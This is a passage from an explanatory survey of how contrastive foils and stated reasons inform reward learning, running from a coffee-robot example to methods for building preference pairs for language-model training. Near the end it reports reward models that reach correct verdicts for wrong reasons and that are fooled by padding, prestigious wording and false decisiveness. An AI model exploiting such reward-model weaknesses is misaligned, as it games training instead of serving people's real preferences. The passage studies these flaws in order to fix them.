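| A over C | "The cup stays upright" | Nothing, for the same reason |
| A over D | "The cup stays upright" | The cup probably matters more than distance |

A reason helps most when the foil was poor. Choices between A and D reveal only the combined weight of distance and the cup. If the owner names whichever advantage matters more to them, a single answer of "the cup" shows that the cup accounts for more than half of that weight.

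Reasons could reveal the exact split if people chose them with the same kind of inconsistency as they choose routes. An owner with weights of 2 and 3 would then name the cup 73% of the time and distance 27%. The log-odds would be 1, the difference between the two weights, which would give the robot the same equation as asking "B or C?". Each reason would carry about eleven times as much information as the choice it explains, because the choice of A over D is so predictable. But all of this depends on the assumption that people pick reasons this way.

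Even a truthful reason leaves things out. Someone explaining why they chose A over B won't mention the cup, which is upright on both routes, and probably won't mention speed, which counts against A. A robot would be wrong to infer from these omissions that the person doesn't care about speed or keeping the cup upright.

A learner also has to record which foil each reason referred to. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people compared pairs of simulated off-road drives and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". A neural network learned to predict both the choice and the reasons, but it predicted the reasons from the preferred drive alone. For the coffee robot, that would mean predicting "distance" from route A when the foil was B, and "cup" from route A when the foil was C. Simulated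 vehicles reached their goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs when they also trained on the learned reward, and in 67.5% when they didn't. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because the learned reward also used people's choices.

### When nobody states the foil

If the robot only asks "Why A?", its owner has to guess what the alternative was. Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people make this guess. They recruited 200 people online, divided them into four groups, and gave everyone the same 15 short stories (three versions each of five scenarios). In one scenario, Sally opens a window in a hot room. The first group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three options the questioner meant, such as why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning.

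The other three groups never saw the why-question. One said what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. Another said which alternative was closest to what happened, and the last said what could have happened instead. Besch and Gerstenberg compared how often each group picked each option. The foils picked by the group that saw the why-question correlated at 0.58 with the answers about what could happen next, 0.62 with those about the closest alternative, and 0.82 with those about what could have happened instead.

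Learning what happened can change which alternatives come to mind. In one version of the story, Frank wants cooler air, and opening the window wouldn't help much. Readers might at first expect Frank to act. Once they learn that Sally opened the window, they may infer that she was hot too or wanted to help Frank. The natural alternative is then that she turns on the air conditioning.

"What could have happened instead?" is nearly the same question as "Rather than what?", which makes the high correlation less surprising. The three options were also fixed in advance, so the study doesn't show which foils people would think of themselves. It is still evidence against the simpler idea that the foil is whatever people expected beforehand.

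Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four language models, sampling 50 answers per question. Llama-3.1-70B matched people's most common foil in 12 of the 15 stories and GPT-5.2 in 10. Two much smaller models matched it in 6 and 5, and guessing would match it in 5. Even for the two better models, judgments about what else could have happened predicted the choice of foil only about half as well as they did for people. GPT-5.2 dates from 2025, so newer models may do better. Fifty samples from one model are also a poor substitute for fifty people, because a model may give the same answer nearly every time.

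One way to answer a question with an unstated foil is to cover every reasonable foil. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, does this for programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, desires and preferences. In the paper's example, a program fetches coffee from a staff kitchen using its own card. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague called Ann, who has a coffee machine, is not in her office. If the questioner asks why the program didn't borrow someone else's card, the answer keeps only two parts, that the program had its own card and that it prefers to use that one. If the questioner names no foil, the program works out an answer for each action it could have taken instead and merges the answers.

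If the coffee robot's owner answered "Why A?" like this, they would say that A stays clear of them, which sets it apart from B, D and E, and keeps the cup upright, which sets it apart from C and D. They would not tell the robot which advantage matters more, and they would not mention speed.

Winikoff also tested explanations on people and received 104 usable responses. People who saw explanations with a specific foil trusted the program about half a point more, on a five-point scale, than those who saw full explanations. But when asked directly which they preferred, people favoured the contrastive explanation in two of the six scenarios and the full one in two others. Winikoff suggests that some foils were not what people had in mind. In one scenario, a robot explained why it flipped a pancake with a spatula rather than tossing it, so it did not mention that the pancake was ready to flip.

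A robot that wants to learn from reasons can avoid the guessing by naming the foil: "Why A rather than D?"

### Asking about each feature

The robot can also ask about the features directly. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, combined ordinary preference queries with questions like "Do you prefer the size of mushroom A or mushroom B?". Their method applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each feature separately. With a weighted-sum reward, the chance of preferring A's value for feature $j$ is

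$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-w_j\Delta_j}}$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the difference in that feature. For routes A and D, the formula predicts that the coffee robot's owner would prefer D's speed 73% of the time, A's distance 88% of the time, and A's cup 95% of the time. Each answer depends on one weight, so a single pair of routes does the work of three minimal pairs.

Real answers may not follow this formula. An owner who likes upright cups will probably say so every time. The robot would then learn that the weight on keeping the cup upright is positive, but would still need the owner's choices between routes to find out how large it is.

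Peng and colleagues also asked people to describe which features mattered, and treated any feature they left out as irrelevant to that choice. The program can then make new training examples by swapping the values of those features between the two options and keeping the same winner. Suppose the owner picks A over D "because the cup stays upright". The program would swap speed, distance, or both:

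| Features swapped | Assumed winner | Assumed loser | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | D | 5 and 1 |
| Speed | Quick, clear, upright | Slow, close, tipped | 6 and 0 |
| Distance | E | C | 3 and 3 |
| Both | B | Slow, clear, tipped | 4 and 2 |

The third row is wrong, because the owner likes E and C equally. A robot trained on these four examples would infer that only the cup matters and rate A, B and E equally. The owner named the cup because it was the most important difference, but the program treated it as the only important one.

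Peng and colleagues considered treating unmentioned features as irrelevant in general, which would have caused larger mistakes because the program could then give those features any value. If an owner chose A over B "because it stays clear of me", the robot would learn that spills don't matter. The method avoids this by swapping only the values in the pair. A and B both keep the cup upright, so swapping those values changes nothing.

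In simulations with mushrooms that had six features, the full method needed fewer examples than ordinary comparisons to learn an accurate reward. Its lead was largest when only one feature mattered, as expected, because the method assumes that unmentioned features are irrelevant. The simulated people listed every feature with a nonzero weight, so the simulations didn't test cases where the foil leads someone to leave out a feature that matters. The method also beat ordinary comparisons in a flight-booking task, where real people wrote the descriptions and GPT-4 converted them into lists of features.

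Then 36 people, in three groups of 12, answered 30 questions each about mushrooms. Their answers gave results similar to the simulations. People who answered feature questions as well as making comparisons took longer and were more frustrated than people who only made comparisons. Those who also wrote descriptions were not significantly slower or more frustrated than the comparison-only group, which is odd because they had the most to do. With 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers also gave everyone a formula for how tasty each mushroom was, so people could read off which features mattered. The study therefore shows that people can pass on reasons they have been given, which is easier than working out their own.

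### Finding a feature that nobody listed

A language model can sometimes suggest the reason instead. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, start with a short list of features and some demonstrations by a person. Their program repeats four steps:

1. Fit weights for the current features to the demonstrations.
2. Work out the best trajectory under those weights.
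3. Show a language model this trajectory and a demonstration, and ask which one feature explains what the person did better.
4. Have the language model write code to measure that feature, and add it to the list.

The foil here is whatever the robot would have done by itself. Suppose the coffee robot considers only speed and distance from the person, weights both correctly, and takes route C. Its owner demonstrates route A. The two routes are equally far from the person and A is slower, so neither feature explains the owner's choice. A language model could use the fact that people dislike spilled coffee to propose the angle of the cup as the missing feature.

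If the robot had to learn the weight of speed from the same demonstration, it might conclude that the owner likes slow routes and choose A itself, which would leave no contrast to explain.

Peng and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o, scoring trajectories from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best possible). In small grid worlds, the method scored between 0.99 and 1.00. The next table shows results for a simulated arm carrying coffee to new places, with one feature missing from the initial list.

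| Missing feature | Full method | Language model lists features without a contrast | Language model also sets the weights | Random trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Height above the table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Angle of the cup | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Distance to the person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

The contrast helped most with the laptop. For distance to the person, it made no clear difference compared with letting the language model write the whole reward. Without a contrast, the language model tended to propose many irrelevant features. These averages come from only three repetitions, and the program used the true features to decide when its list was complete, whereas a robot in a real kitchen would have to ask its owner. The method also depends on the person having the typical preferences the language model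 predicts, so it is likely to miss unusual values.

### Telling people what to look at

A robot may have the right features but have learned some of them badly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, propose a way to identify which ones. When people pay attention to a feature while demonstrating a task, its value should be similar each time. If a person carries a cup past a laptop at distances of 10, 50 and 30 centimetres, they either don't care about the laptop or were concentrating on something else. The demonstrations can't show which, because a weight of zero and a lack of attention produce the same behaviour.

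To judge how much variation is normal, the program simulates demonstrators who do and don't pursue each feature. A language model removes features that few people would care about, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then says which of the remaining features it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. This diagnosis can fail when the kitchen limits what people can show. If every available route keeps the cup upright, the angle never varies, and the robot could conclude that people have taught it their preference about the angle when they had no chance to show one.

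Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, and got worse by 0.018 when it just asked for more demonstrations. It also got worse, by 0.016, when people first watched the robot make its mistake, which was no better than having no guidance. The gain is small, and some of it may come from the program rather than the people, because the program gave special weight to the feature only when the robot named it.

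In their later paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues object that this asks people to repeat something they have already found difficult. They keep the diagnosis but use it to choose preference queries. It determines what the robot believes before the first question:

| Diagnosis of the feature | Starting belief about its weight |
|---|---|
| Taught well | The estimate from the demonstrations, with its uncertainty |
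| Taught poorly | No value more likely than another |
| Probably irrelevant | Close to zero |

For the last group, the program prompts a language model ten times on whether each feature matters, and holds that feature's weight closer to zero the more often the output is no. The robot then picks questions by information gain. Since most of its uncertainty is about the poorly taught features, it tends to choose pairs that differ in those.

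Ordinary active learning starts from the demonstrations without correcting them. If someone taught a feature poorly because their attention lapsed, the robot begins with a wrong belief about that feature and uses its first few questions to correct it. Merker and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations of an arm carrying a coffee cup or a sharp utensil, with one or two features taught poorly. Starting with informed beliefs led to 13.0% more reward after five questions and 11.3% more after ten, averaged over 20 set-ups. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. The advantage shrank when the diagnosis was wrong, because the robot then discarded a good estimate and had to relearn it.

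The robot can also tell the person which features it is unsure about and ask them to focus on those when comparing the trajectories. In the simulations, when one feature was in doubt, this instruction helped for the first few questions, but the learned reward later got worse. The simulated person ignored every other feature, so their answers contained no information about how the feature in doubt trades off against the others. The researchers' model also limits the overall size of the weights, so as that feature's weight grew, the other weights had to shrink, and no answers corrected the balance. The learned reward didn't decline in this way when two features were in doubt.

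In the coffee robot example, such an instruction makes the owner's answer less informative. If the owner looks only at the cup, "A or C?" becomes a minimal pair, because speed no longer affects the answer. The owner then picks A 95% of the time instead of 88%. If the robot thinks the cup's weight is equally likely to be 0 or 3, the expected information gain falls from 0.30 bits to 0.21. The answer is easier to give and to predict, but the robot can no longer learn from it whether the owner would accept a spill to save time.

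Real people did better with the instruction. Each of the twelve participants in the second study used ordinary and informed starting beliefs, each with and without the instruction. After ten questions, the informed beliefs and the instruction had each improved the learned reward by about the same amount, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002 for the interaction). The instruction also made the questions easier to answer and cut the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

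A likely reason for the difference is that real people have lapses of attention that the instruction can correct, while the simulated person had none. Participants may also have ignored the other features less thoroughly than they were told to. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature, and another "liked balancing" the features without help. When people ranked the four versions, the instruction had no significant advantage.

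The study leaves out two difficulties that a household robot would face. The researchers told people what to want, including keeping the cup away from the laptop, and the robot always named the right feature. If the robot named the wrong feature, the instruction would draw people's attention away from the one it needed to learn about. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot becomes more certain, but they haven't tested when to do this or whether changing the instruction would confuse people.

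### Questions that supply no foil

The robot could ask "What matters to you when I bring coffee?" instead of choosing a foil or a feature. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tested open questions like this as part of their approach, *generative active task elicitation* (GATE). GPT-4 questioned each person for up to five minutes and then predicted their answers to new cases. In other versions, it asked yes-or-no questions or invented examples for people to judge. Each of the 388 participants did one of three tasks: saying which news articles they would like, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses are valid.

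The open questions led to better predictions than asking people to write down their preferences, except in the bread task, where the two did about equally well. For news articles, the open questions also did better than having people label real examples. People generally found answering GPT-4's questions no more demanding than writing a description. The questions didn't seem to change people's views, since those who had talked to GPT-4 gave answers to the test cases similar to those of people who hadn't.

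An open question can bring up features that no engineer has listed. Someone who says they play tennis and read *Scientific American* has revealed two interests without seeing an article about either. But such statements rarely show how much of one feature a person would trade for another. "I don't want spills" would add the cup to the coffee robot's list of features, but it could come from an owner with a cup weight of 0.5, who would prefer C to A, or from one with a weight of 3, who would prefer A to C.

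The experiment couldn't detect this problem, because people judged the test cases one at a time. It also didn't compare open questions with preference queries, because the people who labelled articles rated each one separately. The results are good evidence that what people say about their preferences helps predict their later judgments, but they don't show how well those statements predict a choice between two options that each have something the person wants.

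### Whether people know their own reasons

All of these methods rely on people being able to say what influenced them. In the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but they talked about differences in quality, and none of them mentioned position.

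*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes this experiment and a later one in which Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they preferred, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and often gave confident reasons for choosing a face they had rejected, an effect known as *choice blindness*.

Wu looked for the same effect in the kind of work used to train language models, by having 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers. After each of four comparisons, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked why it was better. People noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One person had picked a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When Wu showed them the rejected answer, a garbled one that called Lucifer a planet, they praised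 its "specific and accurate information".

These results show that a fluent and confident reason can be false, and that a reason isn't an independent check on whether the choice was recorded correctly. If a faulty program had recorded D instead of A, the owner might well explain what was good about D.

They are weaker evidence that people misreport their reasons in ordinary preference queries. The stockings differed only in position, so asking people why they chose one invited them to invent another difference. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people give inaccurate reports mainly when they are asked about things they never paid attention to and have to infer an answer instead of remembering it. An owner who has just watched a cup tip over is better able than the shoppers to answer from memory.

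Wu's design also removed the foil by showing one answer by itself, so people could say what was good about it without comparing it with anything. The 9% figure understates how much some of them noticed. Two in five showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who had objected to none of them described the trick afterwards. Some justifications matched the answer the person had originally picked. Many of the preferences may also have been weak, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, where people presumably cared more, they caught between a third and a half of the swaps.

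The coffee robot can test the reasons it gets, so it doesn't have to settle how reliable reasons are in general. An owner who picks A over D "because the cup stays upright" has implied that keeping the cup upright matters more to them than distance. If so, they should usually pick B over C (about seven times in ten with weights of 2 and 3). If they mostly pick C, the robot should trust the choices and treat the reason as a mistake, or as a sign that C has an advantage that isn't on the robot's list.

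## Foils in the training data of language models

The coffee robot can choose each foil based on the answers it already has. Developers of language models usually build tens of thousands of pairs at once, and the foil is whatever a model wrote. Rejected answers are easy to produce this way, but nobody controls how they differ from the chosen ones.

### Where rejected answers come from

A developer often sends the same prompt twice to the model being trained. The two answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A person or, often, another language model picks the better answer, and the other becomes the foil. The answers can also come from other models, as in UltraFeedback, or from people. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), the two options are replies to the same Reddit post and may have little in common.

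Two answers from one model can be just as different. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If one answer opens with a list and the other with a story, they will probably also differ in length, tone and content. The judge gives a single verdict on all of these differences together.

In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama model prompts containing several instructions, such as a word limit, and sampled five answers to each prompt. The winner did at least as well as the loser on every instruction in only 63% of the resulting pairs. In some of the others, the winner broke an instruction that the loser followed, so training on the pair would also teach the model to break it.

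### Revising an answer instead of replacing it

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argued that the two answers should differ as little as possible, so that fewer irrelevant differences compete for the credit. Their method, CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), makes a pair in three steps:

1. The model in training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers a prompt. This is the rejected answer.
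2. A stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, gets the prompt and the answer. Its instructions are to act as a teacher and minimally improve a student's work, making it clearer, more correct and more engaging, and copying whatever needs no correction.
3. The revision becomes the chosen answer.

Nobody compares the two. The revision always wins, which is the situation Pukdee and colleagues warned about.

In the paper's example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. Llama said two were in Paris, and GPT-4-turbo corrected the number to three. But GPT-4-turbo also dropped a closing question and added a remark about Paris being a culinary capital. So even this pair isn't a true minimal pair, and a learner can't tell from it whether the revised answer was preferred for the correct number or for the added remark.

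The mathematics of training suggests why shared text should help. Many developers use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without fitting a separate reward function first. It treats

$$r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

as the reward of answer $y$ and puts it into the Bradley-Terry formula. Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability it gave before training, and β is a setting the developer chooses. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum with one term per token. Up to the point where the two answers diverge, their terms are identical and cancel, just as shared features do. After that point, even an identical sentence cancels only roughly, because it follows different text.

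D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs, all using the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. After filtering, each dataset had between 29,000 and 32,000 pairs. The table shows the average overlap (tokens found in both answers as a share of tokens found in either) and the average number of single-character edits needed to turn one answer into the other. The last two columns show the best improvement, in percentage points, on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

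| How the pair was made | Overlap | Edits | Gain, first version | Gain, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and GPT-4-turbo's revision (CLAIR) | 43% | 1,108 | 7.65 | 5.95 |
| Two answers from Llama, ranked by GPT-4-turbo | 39% | 1,258 | 4.65 | 5.35 |
| Two answers from other models, already ranked in UltraFeedback | 18% | 1,203 | 2.70 | 4.80 |
| Llama's answer and a fresh one from GPT-4-turbo ("Stronger Preferred") | 24% | 1,607 | 2.45 | 5.05 |

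CLAIR raised Llama's score by 7.65 points, from 41.45% to 49.10%, which closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. But each score after training is the best of 90 test results, because the researchers used five training methods and tested the model after each of 18 passes through the data. The first version of the test has 988 questions, so a score near 45% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. On the second version, CLAIR's lead over ranked pairs of Llama answers was only 0.6 points. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, those ranked pairs did better than CLAIR.

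The gain from similar pairs also depended on the training method. DPO only widens the gap between the two answers' probabilities, so the chosen answer can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. With DPO, CLAIR gained 0.55 points on the first version, while ranked pairs of Llama answers gained 4.00. CLAIR's best result came from a new method, APO-zero, which separately pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down.

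### Who wrote the winner

Copying a stronger model is not enough to explain Llama's gain from CLAIR, although GPT-4-turbo helped write every winning answer in that dataset. GPT-4-turbo wrote the winners in the "Stronger Preferred" pairs by itself, yet training on those pairs with APO-zero lowered Llama's best score by 1.70 points on the first version and 4.85 on the second. The harm came from the comparison with the rejected answers, since Llama improved when it imitated the winners and ignored the rejected answers, which is how this dataset got its figures in the table.

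This still doesn't show that CLAIR worked because the differences were small. In the Stronger Preferred pairs, GPT-4-turbo's answer is always preferred and Llama's is always rejected, so Llama can fit the data by picking up GPT-4-turbo's stylistic habits and dropping its own, whether or not those habits make an answer better.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, found that this alone can ruin training. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 on pairs that each combined one of its own answers with one from another model:

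| Which answer won | Average on three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Sometimes its own, sometimes the other model's | 29.4 |
| Always its own | 23.4 |
| Always the other model's | 15.9 |

The model averaged 16.9 on the same benchmarks before this training, so the last set of pairs made it slightly worse. CLAIR's pairs have a milder form of the same flaw, since a revision keeps much of Llama's wording. In a cleaner test of minimal contrast, GPT-4-turbo would write both answers in every pair, and only the amount of overlap between them would vary.

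### How large the gap should be

*AIR* also contains a result that seems to contradict CLAIR. He, Zhang and colleagues had a larger Llama model score answers from 0 to 9, then trained on pairs whose scores were 1 point apart, 2 or 3 apart, or at least 4 apart. The middle group worked best, beating the small gaps by an average of 1.29 points and the large gaps by 5.42. One might expect the smallest gap to work best if answers should differ as little as possible.

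But the two experiments measure different things. In the notation used earlier, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tried to make most entries of the feature difference Δ zero, whereas He, Zhang and colleagues varied the difference in reward, $w\cdot\Delta$. Overlap doesn't determine the difference in reward, since changing one number can ruin an answer and two answers without a sentence in common can be equally good. An editor could satisfy both recommendations with a single small change that shifts the score by two or three points. Neither team varied overlap and score separately, so we don't know whether following both recommendations would help more than following only one.

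A moderate gap was also best in the earlier calculation for a single feature, at a choice rate of about 92%. *AIR* doesn't confirm that calculation, because nobody knows what choice rate a gap of two points corresponds to, and the experiment measured how well the model performed after training, not how accurately it had learned anyone's reward. The moderate gap may have done best for simpler reasons. A gap of one point may just be the judge's error, and when the gap is four or more, the loser is usually bad in obvious ways. The quality of the answers also mattered. With the gaps kept the same, training on pairs whose winner scored at least 8 beat training on pairs whose winner scored 6 or less by 9.35 points.

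Huang and colleagues found that large gaps were better than small ones after they changed the prompts. Suppose a prompt has six instructions. The winner follows the first four, and the loser follows the last three. They replace the two instructions that the winner broke with their opposites, so "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words". The winner now follows all six instructions and the loser follows one, which increases the gap from one to five. The foil hasn't changed, but every difference between the two responses now favours the winner.

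On SysBench, which tests whether a model keeps following instructions through a conversation, this raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 62.5 with ordinary DPO to 67.1. The model followed 83.2% of instructions when trained on pairs that differed on three or more instructions, and 80.9% when the pairs differed on only one.

| Work | What the researchers varied | What worked best |
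|---|---|---|
| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | How the pairs were made, and so how much text they share | Revisions, which share the most |
| He, Zhang and colleagues | Gap in an AI judge's scores | 2 or 3 points out of 9 |
| Huang and colleagues | Number of instructions on which the answers differ | 3 or more, all favouring the winner |

The three results are consistent if a difference harms training mainly when it is irrelevant or favours the rejected answer. That would explain why Huang and colleagues could add differences and still improve training. Their method only works for instructions, though. A developer can ask for a long answer instead of a short one, but can't sensibly reverse a standing value like honesty so that a dishonest answer counts as good.

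### Changing one attribute and teaching indifference

A revision like CLAIR's can change clarity, correctness and tone together. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried to change one attribute at a time in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Their method, Crome, trains a separate reward model, a network that scores answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash first lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer to the prompt, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of them, and Crome treats the better version as the preferred answer. In UltraFeedback, more truthful answers also tend to follow instructions better, and pairs like these can vary one without the other.

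Rewriting an answer to make it clearer may also make it longer, so the reward model could still learn to favour length. To prevent this, Srivastava and colleagues take the same two answers, attach them to an unrelated question, and label the pair a tie. If the question is about taxes and both answers are about poetry, the clearer one is no better than the other. For a tied pair, the training penalty is

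$$-\tfrac12\left[\ln p+\ln(1-p)\right]$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that the first answer wins. The penalty is smallest when $p$ is one half, which requires the two scores to be equal. A reward model that favours length will keep getting these ties wrong, while one that looks at how well an answer deals with the question will get both kinds of pair right.

The researchers started from UltraFeedback and kept the artificial pairs that an ordinary reward model ranked incorrectly or with low confidence. They compared Crome with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, and with training on the original pairs alone. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of labelled pairs, for a reward model based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 that takes both answers as input together.

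| Training data | Overall | Hard chat questions | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

When the reward model instead scored each answer separately, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.0, and RRM did better on the hard chat questions. Crome also did best on 21 of 23 tests in which the researchers changed the wording or added irrelevant text without changing the meaning. This is good evidence that it relies less on superficial features, because the training data contained no examples of those changes. The tied pairs contributed to this. The researchers made them in several ways, and each gave better results than training on the single-attribute pairs without ties.

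But two irrelevant answers are not always equally bad. Someone who asked for a recipe would probably rather receive a poem than instructions for making a bomb, but the tied label trains the reward model to score the two equally. Crome's largest gains were in safety, so this doesn't seem to have hurt its performance on RewardBench.

### Listing the differences before judging

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, leave the pairs as they are and train the reward model to work out which differences matter. Their reward model writes out its reasoning in four stages:

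1. It lists up to six differences, quotes both answers as evidence, and marks each difference as material or immaterial.
2. It turns the material differences into a few rules.
3. It compares the two answers on each rule.
4. It weighs the results and picks a winner.

A difference is material if it changes how useful the answer is, for example by making it wrong or leaving out something the prompt asked for. Length and formatting are immaterial unless the prompt mentions them.

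A much larger Qwen model wrote the training examples. It was given the list of differences but not the answers when it wrote the rules, so it couldn't easily tailor the rules to favour a particular answer. Chen and colleagues used 50,000 of about 109,000 pairs to teach two smaller Qwen models to imitate these examples. They then trained the models further on 5,000 pairs that the model trained by imitation had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. These pairs resemble the questions that active learning favours, because it was uncertain how the model would judge them.

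During this practice, a correct verdict earned a reward equal to the share of reference differences the model had found, and a wrong verdict earned nothing. The next table compares versions of the 8-billion-parameter model. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model detects small errors when the worse answer has a more polished style. The last column shows how often the model reached the correct verdict without finding the reference differences.

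| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right verdict, wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Practice that rewarded only verdicts | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| Practice that rewarded verdicts and differences | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

In the middle row, rewarding only correct verdicts improved accuracy on RewardBench but nearly doubled the rate of correct verdicts reached for the wrong reasons, and the model did worse on the test with misleading style. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore poor evidence that it has learned which differences matter.

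The full version averaged 81.1% across the two benchmarks. GPT-4o, the best proprietary model in the comparison, averaged 79.6%. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and an older reward model, ArmoRM, scored higher on RewardBench alone (90.4%).

Chen and colleagues also used pairs from HelpSteer3 on which human annotators had agreed. The full version found 79.6% of the reference reasons for the preferences, compared with 54.1% for the version that practised only on verdicts. Part of this agreement may come from tendencies that Qwen models share, because another Qwen model wrote out the reference reasons, and Qwen models also wrote the training examples and matched the differences during practice.

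### Explaining what a reward model prefers

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask why a finished reward model scores one answer, the target, above another, the foil. They train a language model to answer this contrastive question with short descriptions of behaviour, such as "Provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process."

The researchers test each explanation by editing the answers. A second language model adds the behaviour to the foil, which should raise its score, and removes it from the target, which should lower its score. This is close to Ylikoski's counterfactual account of explanation, except that the researchers can run the counterfactual.

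In one example, the prompt is to solve $2v-24+26=0$. The target gives several steps and the answer $v=24$, while the foil gives only $v=4$ and a confidence of 95%. Both are wrong, since $v=-1$, so correctness can't explain why the reward model scored the target 4.8 and the foil 2.4. Adding steps to the foil raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the target lowered its score by 3.6.

He, Wu and colleagues first trained the explainer to imitate 4,825 sets of explanations by GPT-4o. They then had it propose explanations for 4,000 more pairs of answers and trained it on these with DPO. The chosen explanations passed both edits, while the rejected ones were plausible but failed at least one. The researchers evaluated the explainer on 300 new pairs, with three explanations per pair. The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter explainer's explanations of three reward models passed both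 edits.

| Source of the explanation | FsfairX | Skywork | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| Explainer before feedback from edits | 32% | 27% | 38% |
| Explainer after feedback from edits | 48% | 41% | 43% |

If each edit moved the score up or down at random, about a quarter of the explanations would pass both. The trained explainer clearly does better than that, but more than half of its explanations still fail. The test is also lenient, because a change of any size in the right direction counts as a pass.

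He, Wu and colleagues used the explanations to make better foils. They looked for behaviours that the reward model scored highly when it disagreed with people. For RM-Mistral they found six, including padding, prestigious-sounding language and unwarranted decisiveness. They then added these behaviours to rejected answers, left the chosen answers unchanged, and retrained the reward model. These pairs put the irrelevant features in the rejected answer so that those features no longer predict which answer is chosen, whereas a minimal pair removes the irrelevant difference.

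Retraining RM-Mistral with the special foils raised its score on RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial tricks fool a reward model, from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 76.2%, so the foils account for only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points. The pattern was similar for the other two reward models.

This kind of explanation can show that a reward model scores padded answers higher, but not whether the people who supplied the preferences liked padding. They may have liked it, or the longer answers may have been better in other ways.

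### Whose values the labels contain

None of these experiments tested whether training had recovered a particular person's values. MixEval-Hard tests models on factual and reasoning questions with known answers. Its rankings of language models closely match those from Chatbot Arena votes, but those votes pool many people's tastes. RewardBench measures agreement with predetermined labels. The HelpSteer3 test comes closest to measuring human preferences, but it includes only pairs on which annotators agreed.

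This is enough for some purposes. Almost everybody wants correct arithmetic, so a developer doesn't need to learn how much one user cares about it. But people disagree about length, tone and caution, and the methods build in assumptions about how much these matter. Crome treats length as irrelevant unless Gemini lists it as a mark of quality. RightDiff's instructions define it as immaterial unless the prompt mentions it, and they rank the remaining considerations, with factual accuracy first and safety fifth. In the example about South Africa's president, length was one possible reason for the person's choice, but RightDiff's rules would exclude it even if it was the real reason.

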